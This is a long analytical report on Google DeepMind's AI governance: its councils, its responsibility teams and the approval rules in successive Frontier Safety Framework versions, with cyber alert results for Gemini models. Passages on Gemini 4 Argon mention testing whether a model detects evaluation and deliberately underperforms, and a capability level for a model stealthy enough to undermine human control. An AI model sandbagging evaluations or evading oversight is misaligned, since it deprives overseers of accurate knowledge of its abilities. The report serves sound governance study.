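The change was reasonable because a central team would have had trouble keeping up with a workload that doubled in a year, and a company-wide process can reach products whose developers would never have asked for an ethics review. But a compliance check mainly establishes whether a product breaks a rule. Many of the problems that reviewers found in Imagen broke no law, and noticing them took people with time to think about the product. Google continued to assess its models and products for social harm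 after January 2024, but no public evidence shows whether the assessments became stricter or more lenient.

The reviewers joined an organization under strain. In February 2024 Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in which people of other races sometimes replaced white people. Google paused Gemini's image generation, and Pichai called the results "completely unacceptable", according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. Trust and Safety managers asked for volunteers to stand by over a weekend and test Gemini's answers on sensitive topics. At the same time Google was laying off a few of the roughly 250 people in one Trust and Safety group, according to Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024). Some employees working on the safety and accuracy of Google's AI had felt disempowered over the previous year as the company released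 products faster.

Imagen had made too many people light-skinned, and Gemini made roughly the opposite error. The restructuring is unlikely to have been the main cause of Gemini's error, because it came only weeks before the error and Google must have developed the feature earlier.

On April 18, 2024, Pichai told employees about two changes to responsibility work:

- The Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". These were the teams that Croak had taken over in 2021.
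- "Other responsibility teams" had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where Google was spending more on testing AI. Pichai did not name them, but the timing suggests that he meant Responsible Innovation, perhaps among others.

He expected the changes to clarify who was accountable for what and to improve the flow of information between people working on models, people working on products, and users. He also announced standard launch requirements for AI features and more red teaming.

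The moves were part of a larger reorganization that concentrated AI model development in Google DeepMind, mainly to help Google work faster. SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup* (2024) cited a Business Insider report that the reorganization gave Hassabis considerably more power. The responsible AI researchers could now raise a problem while a model was still in training, when it is easier to fix. But they also worked for the same management as the people whose models they studied, and that management was competing with OpenAI.

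A month later Google described assessing risk at two stages. Staff first assess a model across its possible uses, then assess it again when a team builds it into a product, because the risks may differ there. For example, a model that gives harmless answers to adults may be unsuitable for a children's tutoring app. The April moves fit these stages well because they put researchers close to the models and reviewers close to the products, although Google did not explicitly assign the stages to the two organizations. Laurie Richardson, the head of Trust and Safety, signed this report and the next one, which Google (2025) published in February with its rewritten AI Principles.

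### The AI responsibility team in mid-2026

By mid-2026 Google DeepMind had an AI responsibility team of about 90 people under Helen King. The team's job was to find out what harm the company's models could do. The Russian technology site iXBT.com (2026) reported that it assessed Gemini for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Safety researchers usually group these with radiological risks, such as dirty bombs, under the abbreviation CBRN. Such tests mainly check whether a model gives someone substantially more help with making or using a weapon than they could find without it. DIGITIMES indicated that the team also looked for cybersecurity threats in new models.

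The team's other known subject was how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects that Blueprint for Free Speech mentioned. In 2023, Google had worked on a related problem by limiting Bard's claims to be human and commissioning a Gallup survey on how people's tendency to humanize chatbots affects how they use them.

These two kinds of work require different methods. An expert in biology can read a model's answer and judge whether it would help someone make a weapon. Dependence on a chatbot, however, may develop over hundreds of conversations in which every answer looks harmless, and it may affect only some users. Researchers therefore have to study people over time, and a product may reach millions of users before they have results.

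The weapons tests resemble those of the AGI safety researchers in Frontier Safety, and it is unclear how the two groups divided the work. It is also unclear whether Gabriel and the laboratory's other philosophers belonged to King's team, or how many of the team's members came from Google Research. The group that moved in April 2024 had been growing to 200 people three years earlier, so it had either shrunk a great deal or sent many members to other parts of the laboratory.

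## The councils and their predecessors

Helen King, who led the responsibility team, also co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews Google DeepMind's work against Google's AI Principles. The other council, the AGI Safety Council, deals with extreme risks from future systems. Google's public descriptions of the two are only a few sentences long and do not include a charter or a record of decisions, so outsiders have to infer the councils' powers largely from the wording.

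### The Responsibility and Safety Council

In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page listed King and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, as the council's chairs. King was a senior director in April 2025 (Dragan and colleagues) and a vice president by the time *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* came out (Richardson and King, 2026).

The other members rotate. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a letter answering questions from the British government, describes them as senior leaders from the laboratory's various teams and functions. Leaders that senior are hard to ignore, but some of them probably run projects that the council reviews. According to TNW, Ibrahim's own job covered business operations and growth as well as responsible development.

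The letter also gives the fullest account of how a model reaches the council:

1. The Responsible Development and Innovation team, a different group from Google's Responsible Innovation team, asks whether a proposed model or update poses ethical or safety risks.
2. If it may, the team and the model's developers write an Ethics and Safety Assessment. This describes specific risks and benefits, how they might come about and what safeguards the developers plan. The authors update it as development continues, often with help from outside experts.
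3. Testers evaluate the most important models. In 2023 the tests for language models covered content safety and fairness, and the laboratory was developing others for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or replicating without human help.
4. The council considers the assessment and the test results, then makes "recommendations about whether to proceed" with developing or releasing the model. It can also recommend conditions.

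While the council meets, the developers work on safeguards with other teams. According to the letter, the council sometimes prompts new safeguards, such as SynthID, a tool that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated content. By February 2025, Google's launch requirements for applications that generate audiovisual content included SynthID or a similarly robust way of showing where the content came from, according to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025). The report does not credit the council with this requirement.

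The council's standard is the AI Principles, which leave a lot to judgment. The core of the 2025 version is that Google should pursue AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Two reviewers can accept this rule and still reach opposite conclusions about a model that would help many students but make some of them dependent on it.

The published wording clearly gives the council the power to advise. According to Google DeepMind's page, it "evaluates" projects, "advising and partnering" with the teams that run them. Belias used nearly the same words in September 2024 slides titled *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*, so the company has described the council this way for some time. The 2023 letter describes the strongest role, because a recommendation on "whether to proceed" can be a recommendation to stop, but the letter does not state who accepts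 or rejects it.

Review is probably mandatory for risky models, but this is not certain. The letter describes a process that applies to all of the laboratory's AI development, which suggests that developers cannot skip the assessment. However, it does not state that every assessed model goes to the council or that developers must wait for the council's answer. None of these descriptions gives either council the power to approve or veto a model, though both have a further role under the Frontier Safety Framework when a model reaches an alert threshold.

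### The AGI Safety Council

Shane Legg still led the AGI Safety Council in March 2026. According to Dragan and colleagues, the council "analyzes AGI risk and best practices, making recommendations on safety measures". It also helps protect the lab's processes, systems and research against extreme risks from powerful AGI, according to Google DeepMind's page.

This differs from judging one project at a time. For example, the council might recommend that the laboratory monitor every AI agent its engineers use internally. That would affect dozens of projects, including some that a project review would have found harmless. It would also cost more, and someone with authority over all those projects would have to adopt it.

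Much less is known about how this council works. Google has not described an equivalent of the Ethics and Safety Assessment for it or named any member other than Legg. The verbs "analyzes" and "making recommendations" show only that the council can give advice, the lowest grade of authority, though Legg's seniority may give that advice more weight in practice. Because he also sponsored the AGI safety researchers, the council had good access to technical expertise but limited independence from the people who supplied it.

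The responsibility side ran the AGI Safety Council's daily business. Google DeepMind's job advertisement *AGI Safety Manager* was for someone to "manage the operation of our AGI Safety Council" as a member of the Responsible Development and Innovation team. The same team prepared the assessments for the Responsibility and Safety Council, so the two councils shared at least some staff, although they dealt with different kinds of risk.

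Dragan and colleagues write that the two councils work closely together to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. An AGI project could therefore come before both. The published descriptions do not place either council above the other, so they don't show which view would prevail if, for example, the Responsibility and Safety Council thought that the benefits of a research partnership outweighed its risks and Legg's council wanted to postpone it.

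| | Responsibility and Safety Council | AGI Safety Council |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders in March 2026 | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Shane Legg |
| Other members | Rotating senior leaders of the laboratory (as of 2023) | Unclear |
| What comes before it | Ethics and Safety Assessment; tests of the model | Unclear |
| Standard | Google's AI Principles | AI Principles in work with the other council; otherwise unclear |
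| What it produces | Recommendations on whether to proceed and under what conditions | Analysis of AGI risk; recommendations on safety measures |
| Key verbs | "evaluates", "advising" | "analyzes", "making recommendations" |
| Authority the wording supports | Advice; mandatory review likely for risky models | Advice |

### Google's other review bodies

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum decides whether to release a model. Google does not mention either of the laboratory's councils in its 2026 account of its governance forums. The simplest explanation is that the councils only advise, but Google has not said whether the forum receives their recommendations or has to respond to them. The same people may also sit on more than one body.

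A year earlier, in its 2025 report, Google had instead described the decision-makers as "executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI, who studied the test results, safeguards and risks before making a launch decision. They also oversaw the company's AI frameworks and policies. These reviewers could stop a launch if the decision was really theirs, but they were executives of the company that wanted to launch.

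Google assesses applications built on the models separately, through central expert risk reviews and several forums for particular kinds of application. The Responsibility and Safety Council's remit covers Google DeepMind's own research, projects and collaborations, so it probably has little say over a Gemini feature in Google's advertising business, for example. The Gemini app may be an exception, because its team is now part of Google DeepMind.

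The AGI Futures Council, which includes directors of Alphabet, is more senior than the laboratory's councils. Its subjects include technical safety and security, spreading the benefits of AGI, ambitious scientific projects and international standards. With such a broad agenda, it is unlikely to examine individual models in detail.

Some investors had asked for more formal oversight by the board. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) published a shareholder proposal to make the board's Audit and Compliance Committee explicitly responsible for overseeing AI and checking that management fully implemented the AI Principles. The committee's charter already covered privacy, security and human rights. The proposal would have given directors a duty to supervise managers, whereas the AGI Futures Council brings directors and managers together to make recommendations.

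Google's company-wide reviewers once had more explicit powers than any of the advisory councils. *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated Google summary, states that reviewers "decide whether to pursue or not pursue" an application. A council of senior executives made decisions that might affect several products. Reviewers used past decisions as precedents.

In 2018, after an early review, Google decided not to offer software developers a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through important technical and policy questions. Facial recognition can help people organize their photos, but a general-purpose service could also let customers identify strangers, and Google would have had little control over how they used it. Most of the other early cases met the AI Principles.

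By 2022 the language was softer, and Google wrote that the Responsible Innovation team's reviewers provided "launch guidance".

The 2023 letter to the British government also names a Responsible AI Council, a group of senior executives that assessed new and high-risk issues in developing and releasing models. The council is missing from the list of forums in the 2026 report. Google may have dissolved it, renamed it or left it out. Because the names change so often, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a new body has inherited the powers of an old one.

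### The 2014 ethics board and the talks on autonomy

The first body meant to oversee DeepMind's AI was an ethics board, which Google reportedly promised to set up to prevent misuse when it bought the company in 2014. The board's members were still secret in 2017, and Google's 2018, 2023 and 2026 accounts of its review bodies do not mention the board. It is unclear whether Google formally dissolved it, and there is no public record of the board changing or stopping a project.

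The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had also negotiated with Google for more autonomy, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, but that the talks had failed. The two disagreed about ethical oversight as well.

DeepMind had needed wealthy backers from the start, and this dependence weakened its position. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to a conference for one minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the event. By 2019 DeepMind was losing £477 million a year, or about $660 million. Google wanted commercial uses for the research and had already applied some of it to Android phone batteries and data-center energy use. It had little reason to pay for a laboratory it could no longer direct.

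The failure of the talks matters for every later council because a separate legal structure could have given DeepMind's leaders, or independent trustees, a right to refuse Google that Google could not remove on its own. An internal council has only the authority that the company's management gives it, and it could lose even a formal veto in a reorganization.

### The Institutional Review Committee and AlphaFold

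Before the merger with Google Brain, DeepMind reviewed its work through its Institutional Review Committee. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) reported in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* that the committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members could suggest changing or slowing a line of research or an application. Their role was again advisory, but the frequency of the meetings suggests that review was a routine part of the laboratory's work.

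The Responsibility and Safety Council almost certainly succeeded this committee. In October 2023 the laboratory told the British government that the council had been meeting for more than five years, but in September 2022 DeepMind still called its review body the Institutional Review Committee. The two had nearly the same remit, and the laboratory described both as helping teams "pioneer responsibly". No source states outright that one replaced the other, but a change of name is much more likely than two parallel bodies doing the same job. The change probably happened around the time of the merger in April 2023.

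The change seems to have involved more than the name. The laboratory described the committee's members as experts from a range of disciplines and the council's members as senior leaders. The written standard also changed. DeepMind had its own Operating Principles, which it could revise itself, though they were consistent with Google's AI Principles. The council applies Google's AI Principles, so its standard changed when Google rewrote them in 2025.

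AlphaFold is the best-documented case from the committee's time. As DeepMind prepared for an international protein-prediction contest in 2020, it realized that the program might solve a problem that had occupied biologists for 50 years. DeepMind also had to consider whether accurate predictions could help someone make a dangerous protein. It lacked expertise in some of these areas, so it consulted outside experts.

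Their advice changed DeepMind's assessment in several ways:

- On misuse, the discussions made it clearer that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because many practical obstacles remained. Many experts argued for free and widespread access.
- On accuracy, besides persuading DeepMind to keep the low-confidence predictions, they advised it on how to label them.
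- On fairness, they warned that well-funded fields might benefit most and urged DeepMind to help researchers who study neglected tropical diseases.

The committee then "endorsed" a set of releases based on this advice. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* along with the program's code. It also opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, which later grew to more than 200 million predicted structures. The database marks which parts of each prediction are reliable. DeepMind also formed partnerships with groups working on neglected diseases, such as one studying Chagas disease.

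The review process clearly changed a decision here, since DeepMind might otherwise have published fewer predictions. It is harder to determine how much the committee itself contributed, because the outside experts supplied the decisive argument. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, who were senior staff describing their own laboratory's success, do not report any disagreement between the committee and the AlphaFold team. Kavukcuoglu has run the laboratory since August 2026, so its current head has at least defended this kind of review in public.

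A similar review preceded AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in May 2024. This version also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, which makes it more useful for designing drugs and raises new questions about misuse. During AlphaFold's development, the laboratory consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields such as virology, DNA synthesis and national security. The assessment compared the model with existing resources, including a public protein database and other AI tools for biology. The comparison matters because a model adds little danger if an attacker can already get the same information elsewhere.

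A "council of senior internal experts" then reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback, according to Google. This review ended in a release, as the first AlphaFold review had. The council was probably the Responsibility and Safety Council, but Google does not name it or describe what its feedback changed.

### The external advisory council of 2019

Google also sought advice from outside the company. In 2018 it wrote its AI Principles after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. Later that year it promised to add an external advisory group to its internal reviews, and in March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* described the council's purpose as giving impartial guidance on the company's AI.

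Kent Walker, Google's head of Global Affairs, announced the external advisory board. Statt reported in *Google creates external advisory board to monitor it for unethical AI use* that the members' fields ranged from mathematics and engineering to philosophy, psychology and foreign policy. Google dissolved the board in April, little more than a week after the announcement, because employees protested against the choice of one member.

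The council could only have given advice, so no one lost a veto when it ended. But a standing group can ask about projects the company has not brought to it, and its members can resign publicly if the company ignores them. The experts DeepMind consulted about AlphaFold had a narrower role because the laboratory chose both them and the subject.

### The councils after the 2026 reorganization

No public source shows whether the two councils, or their chairs, remained in place after the changes of August and September 2026. The most recent published description of the councils dates from March. When Pichai and Hassabis announced the new management in August, they did not mention either council, Ibrahim or King. DIGITIMES and Blueprint for Free Speech reported that King's team moved to Global Affairs and that staff feared losing independence and access, but their coverage does not establish whether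 King kept her seat on the council.

The transfer posed a greater risk to the Responsibility and Safety Council. If King remains a chair, one of the council's two leaders now works outside the laboratory. That could make her more independent of Kavukcuoglu, but it also puts her in the division that lobbies governments for Google. If she has left the council, it has lost the chair whose main job was responsibility. Ibrahim's current position is unknown.

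The Responsible Development and Innovation team prepared the assessments for one council and managed the other. It may have been among the roughly 90 people who moved, since King led responsibility work, but no source confirms this. If it did move, Global Affairs would now administer even the AGI Safety Council, although Legg and the technical researchers who inform the council apparently stayed in the laboratory.

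## Who decides when a model reaches a danger threshold

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google wrote that bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council would approve its response whenever a model came close to a dangerous level of ability. That gave the two councils more authority than Google's usual descriptions of them suggest. Google removed the sentence seven months later and has not named an approver in either version since.

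### From risk domain to release

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 as an exploratory framework for risks it thought models could not yet pose, and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. The latest version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), covers four risk domains. Three concern misuse: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The fourth combines misalignment with AI research, because a model that greatly speeds up AI development could make every other AI risk harder to manage.

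For each domain, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm. It then defines a critical capability level as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause such harm. A model reaches the cyber level, for example, if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm. Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of these covers a model so stealthy and aware of its situation that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

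Google calls its main tests early warning evaluations. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power, so the results also reflect what other people could build with it. Google commits to a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has gained abilities that could undermine the earlier case for release.

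In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models with every sixfold increase in effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Because that schedule was tied to training, it would also have covered a powerful model that Google used only internally. Google still checks new versions for large gains in ability when it finishes a training run, but it now firmly commits to a full assessment only for models it releases.

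An alert threshold is set slightly below the critical level to leave a margin for progress between assessments. Suppose a model that solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks is at the critical level, and models typically gain 15 percentage points between assessments. The threshold would then have to be 65% or lower, because a model scoring above 65% could reach the critical level before the next assessment. Google can also use expert judgment, not just test scores, to set the threshold.

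When a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, consulting outside experts if necessary. Most plans rely on two kinds of safeguards. Security measures keep people from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Deployment measures hinder misuse after release, for instance by training the model to refuse requests, monitoring its use and closing accounts.

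If Google considers the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may also include changing the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, since a threshold that is too low produces false alarms. But it also lets Google respond to one alarm by making the next less likely, and Google does not specify who must agree to the change.

If a model has reached neither a critical nor a tracked level, Google considers the risk acceptable, and the framework requires no further approval for release. If it has reached a critical level, the developers must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that they have reduced the risk enough. Google may then release the model outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk.

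The reviewers may consider how many people will get access and what other companies already offer. If a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Gemini adds less risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but each release makes the next one easier to justify, at Google or another company.

The framework restricts release more than development. Google can keep developing a model that has reached a critical level without the deployment safeguards, as long as it considers the security around the weights adequate. In the domain of AI research and misalignment, the reviewers must also approve high-risk uses inside the company, such as having a model automate AI research.

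Approval therefore becomes mandatory only after a model is judged to have reached the danger threshold. Google does not say who makes that judgment or who could challenge it.

### What the councils could approve in February 2025

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) placed approval earlier, at the alert threshold. It required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve the response plan and gave three councils as examples, joined by "and/or": the laboratory's own AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council.

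Approval is much stronger than the evaluating and advising that Google DeepMind usually ascribes to the Responsibility and Safety Council. If a plan needs approval, at least one body must be able to withhold it. But the rest of the sentence leaves open which body that is:

- "Such as" makes the three councils examples, so Google could have used a body that it had not listed.
- "And/or" means that the approval of one council could be enough.
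- "Appropriate" means that someone had to choose the approvers in each case, and Google did not specify who.

Suppose a model had reached the cyber alert threshold, and the AGI Safety Council wanted to stop training while the Responsibility and Safety Council was satisfied with extra monitoring. Google could have followed its own text by taking the monitoring plan to the Responsibility and Safety Council alone. If the councils' views had been reversed, it could have gone to the AGI Safety Council instead. Under this wording, the councils might have a role in approval, but none of them had a veto.

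Approving the plan was also different from approving the release. In version 2.0, a plan could put deployment or further development on hold until adequate safeguards were available, so a council reviewing a plan could presumably have asked for a pause. Google did not specify whether the model had to wait if the council rejected the plan, or whether an executive could overrule the council. Before a model at a critical level could be released to the general public, an unnamed "corporate governance body" also had to find the safety case adequate.

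Only Legg's AGI Safety Council had a task of its own, which was to periodically review how Google implemented the framework. It could therefore have noticed if others were ignoring the procedure, even when it had no say over a particular model.

People from both sides of the laboratory wrote version 2.0. King, who led responsibility work, and Dragan, who led AI Safety and Alignment, helped lead the project, along with Hassabis and Dafoe. The contributors included Legg, Ibrahim, the ethicist Iason Gabriel and Kent Walker, the head of Global Affairs. According to Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the laboratory had already used the framework in governing Gemini 2.0.

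### How the approvers disappeared from the text

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, described the September 2025 version as expanding the risk domains and refining the risk assessment. It added harmful manipulation as a risk domain, for example. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) no longer had a governance section. It omitted the names of the three councils, the sentence on approving response plans, and the passage on putting development on hold.

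Version 3.1 again has a governance section, of one paragraph. In it, Google says it has clearly allocated responsibility for assessing and reducing risks, and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". Escalation usually means passing a difficult decision to someone more senior, but Google does not say who that would be.

| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
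|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a response plan | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Named approvers | Three councils, as examples | None | None |
| Approval of a model at a critical level | Before general public release | Before any external release; for AI research, also before large-scale internal use | Before any external release; for AI research and misalignment, also before high-risk internal use |
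| Who gives that approval | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | "Appropriate governance function" | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Pause in development | A possible response | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who reviews the framework or its use | AGI Safety Council | Unnamed corporate governance bodies | Unnamed corporate governance bodies |

The table omits version 1.0 because it was written before Google had much experience with the procedure. At that time, Google DeepMind wrote that it would "formulate a response plan" after a model passed a set of early warning tests.

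Some of the changes since February 2025 made the framework stricter. A safety case now needs approval before any external release, whereas version 2.0 required this only for releases to the general public without significant restrictions. Google also removed a statement in version 2.0 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

Other changes made the critical levels harder for outsiders to check. In version 2.0, a model reached one of the two cyber levels if it reduced the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with 2024 technology. Since version 3.0, the criterion has been whether the model's help would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". The newer criterion concerns damage, which matters more to people than the attacker's budget, but test results are easier to compare with a tenfold saving than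 with an estimate of expected harm.

Google also loosened its definition of the level for AI research. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, and Google removed that figure in version 3.0. The company concedes that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. Looser definitions leave more to the judgment of the people applying them, so it matters more that Google stopped naming the approvers at the same time.

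It is unclear why Google removed the councils' names. The laboratory's website still described both councils in March 2026, so they had not been dissolved. Google may have wanted the freedom to reorganize its committees without rewriting the framework. It may also have given the decisions to the Launch Review forum, which was approving model releases by February 2026 and could be the "governance function" in the newer versions. The councils may still approve response plans in practice, but Google no longer commits to asking them.

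### The cyber alert on Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google ran additional cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro because its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to ConductAtlas, a website that analyzes AI companies' documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold, but Google concluded that it did not give attackers enough help to reach the critical level. In response, Google wrote in the model card, which ConductAtlas quotes, "We continue to deploy mitigations in this domain."

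Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, had already recorded the same outcome in November 2025 for a Gemini model that Google had tested against the two cyber levels of version 2.0. That model crossed the alert threshold for helping attackers but reached neither critical level. The tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

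An alert threshold is meant to signal that a model could reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Several models have reached the alert threshold, and each time Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Google may well be right, because it deliberately sets the alert threshold early. The alert also had a practical effect, since it led to extra tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But once successive models all exceed the threshold, it no longer distinguishes between them, and the decision depends on Google's estimate of how far each model is from the critical level.

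The public accounts do not identify the people who made that estimate. In its February 2026 progress report, Google says that "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy" Gemini 3. The company gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to the model and obtained assessments from outside firms, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. These evaluators could report their findings, but Google made the decision. The Launch Review forum probably approved the release, since that is its stated role.

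It is unclear whether either council approved the response plan for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists version 3.0 as the latest update of the framework, so the sentence on approval in the February version no longer applied. A council could have recommended a delay, but version 3.0 did not require anyone to wait for its opinion.

Under version 3.1, an alert alone would lead to the same result. A model that has reached the alert threshold but no critical or tracked level needs a response plan, but under the framework Google can release it without the governance function's approval. The ordinary launch review still applies, so anyone at the company who wanted to stop the release would have to do so through that review or persuade the assessors that the model had reached a critical level.

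### Gemini 4

Google has since released more capable models. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026. Version 3.1 allows Google to skip the full assessment for small, private releases of this kind if the governance function considers the remaining risk acceptable, even if the model has reached a critical level. It is unclear whether Google used this exception for Argon.

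The exception has a reasonable purpose, which is to give security specialists early access so they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool. A few known partners are also easier to monitor than the public. But the governance function may have to accept a risk before Google has fully measured it, so its members' judgment and independence matter more than usual.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. Google assessed the model against critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and against the new tracked levels. In the weapons tests, it also checked whether Argon recognized that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. A model that hides its abilities in any of these tests could stay below an alert threshold it would otherwise cross.

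Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. The critical level for acceleration requires a substantial increase in the rate of AI progress, so these findings suggest that Argon had not reached it. The assessment takes considerable judgment because Google has to estimate how fast its researchers would have progressed without the model.

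The public explanation of Argon's safety came from the technical side. Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on October 13. King, one of the three people who had announced version 3.0 a year earlier, was not an author. Her team had moved to Global Affairs the month before the post. Who wrote a blog post is weak evidence of who approves a model, but it shows that Dragan still spoke publicly for Google on safety after the reorganization.

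Another model followed two weeks later. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. The skills that help a company find weaknesses in its own software can also help an attacker, so this kind of progress brings models closer to the critical cyber level. Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory and is responsible for the success of its models. If he or his subordinates also control the governance function, the people who accept the risk are not independent of those who want the release.

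### Outside criticism and the law

The most detailed outside criticism of the current approval rules is *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 commentary by a staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The commentary is a personal view, but GovAI is familiar with the framework because it advised Google on version 2.0.

The commentator calls the new governance section "thin" because it leaves out who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The last omission matters especially at a company with separate safety and responsibility teams, because the framework has no public rule for settling a disagreement between them over whether a model is ready.

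The commentator sees external accountability as another weakness. Google involves outside experts "as needed" but does not commit to when it will consult them or what information they will receive. Anthropic, by comparison, has promised to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. An outside review would not give anyone at Google a veto, but it could reveal that the company had overruled its own specialists.

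The commentator still considers version 3.1 an improvement. The tracked levels let Google act before a risk becomes severe, and the recommended security for models at the misuse levels now includes protection against insiders. However, the level for stealth and situational awareness is vaguely defined, and it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. This also affects governance, because the governance function's approval becomes mandatory once a model reaches a tracked level.

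Critics can only judge the process by what Google publishes, and the company does not always publish on time. Fortune (2025) reported, for example, that it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

The law now requires companies to assign responsibility for these risks but leaves them considerable freedom in how they do it. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they must define responsibilities for managing severe risks and provide adequate resources for that work. METR (2025), an AI evaluation nonprofit, included these duties in a sample framework based on the code. California's frontier AI law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing their internal governance practices. Neither the code nor SB-53 requires a company to give an internal council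 a veto.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet these obligations, according to the GovAI commentary, whereas Google appears to rely on the Frontier Safety Framework itself. This may explain why a governance section returned in version 3.1. The section's statement that responsibilities are defined "across all levels of the organization" resembles what the European code calls for. A regulator may be able to obtain the details, but the public version does not show whether either of the laboratory's councils can still refuse anything.

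## Risks that both sides could claim

Google has not published a rule for dividing risks between its AGI safety and responsibility teams. The way the two sides describe their work suggests four possible rules:

- **Time:** responsibility staff handle harm that AI does now or will do soon, and AGI safety researchers handle harm from future systems.
- **Severity:** responsibility staff handle moderate harm, and AGI safety researchers handle severe harm.
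- **Source:** responsibility staff handle people who misuse AI, and AGI safety researchers handle bad behavior by the system itself.
- **Method:** responsibility staff study people and society, and AGI safety researchers do machine learning research.

All four rules classify many projects the same way. Under any of them, a survey of students who cheat with Gemini would be responsibility work, and an experiment on whether a future model could deceive its overseers would be AGI safety work. Only risks that the rules classify differently can distinguish between them. For those risks, author lists and job advertisements are the best public evidence of who does the work, although an advertisement shows only what Google wanted a new employee to do.

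### Weapons

A model that helped someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon would cause severe harm, yet responsibility staff write many of the tests for this risk. They belong to the Responsible Development and Innovation team, which also prepared ethics assessments for the Responsibility and Safety Council. In Google DeepMind's *Chemist*, a job advertisement, the team sought a specialist in organic synthesis to find out where a model might help someone make chemical weapons. The chemist would brief executives, "directly influencing deployment 'Go/No-Go' decisions". Google DeepMind's *Nuclear Engineer* compares writing tests for nuclear risks to writing exams for students. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, CBRN* labels this field "AI Responsibility".

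The team was still hiring after King's group moved to Global Affairs. *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026) described an October advertisement for a nuclear expert in the same team, still under DeepMind's name. The team may have stayed in the laboratory, or it may have moved and kept its name.

The tests on Gemini 3 Pro show why the work needs such specialists. A tester has to know the field well to notice that a correct answer leaves out the difficult step. According to Google, the model answered multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and experts then tried to get more out of it than an attacker could find on the web. Its answers were mostly accurate but usually lacked the detail an attacker would need. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable, but contained little that was not already online.

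An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, came closer to the critical level. Google at first could not rule out that it had reached that level for weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it had not.

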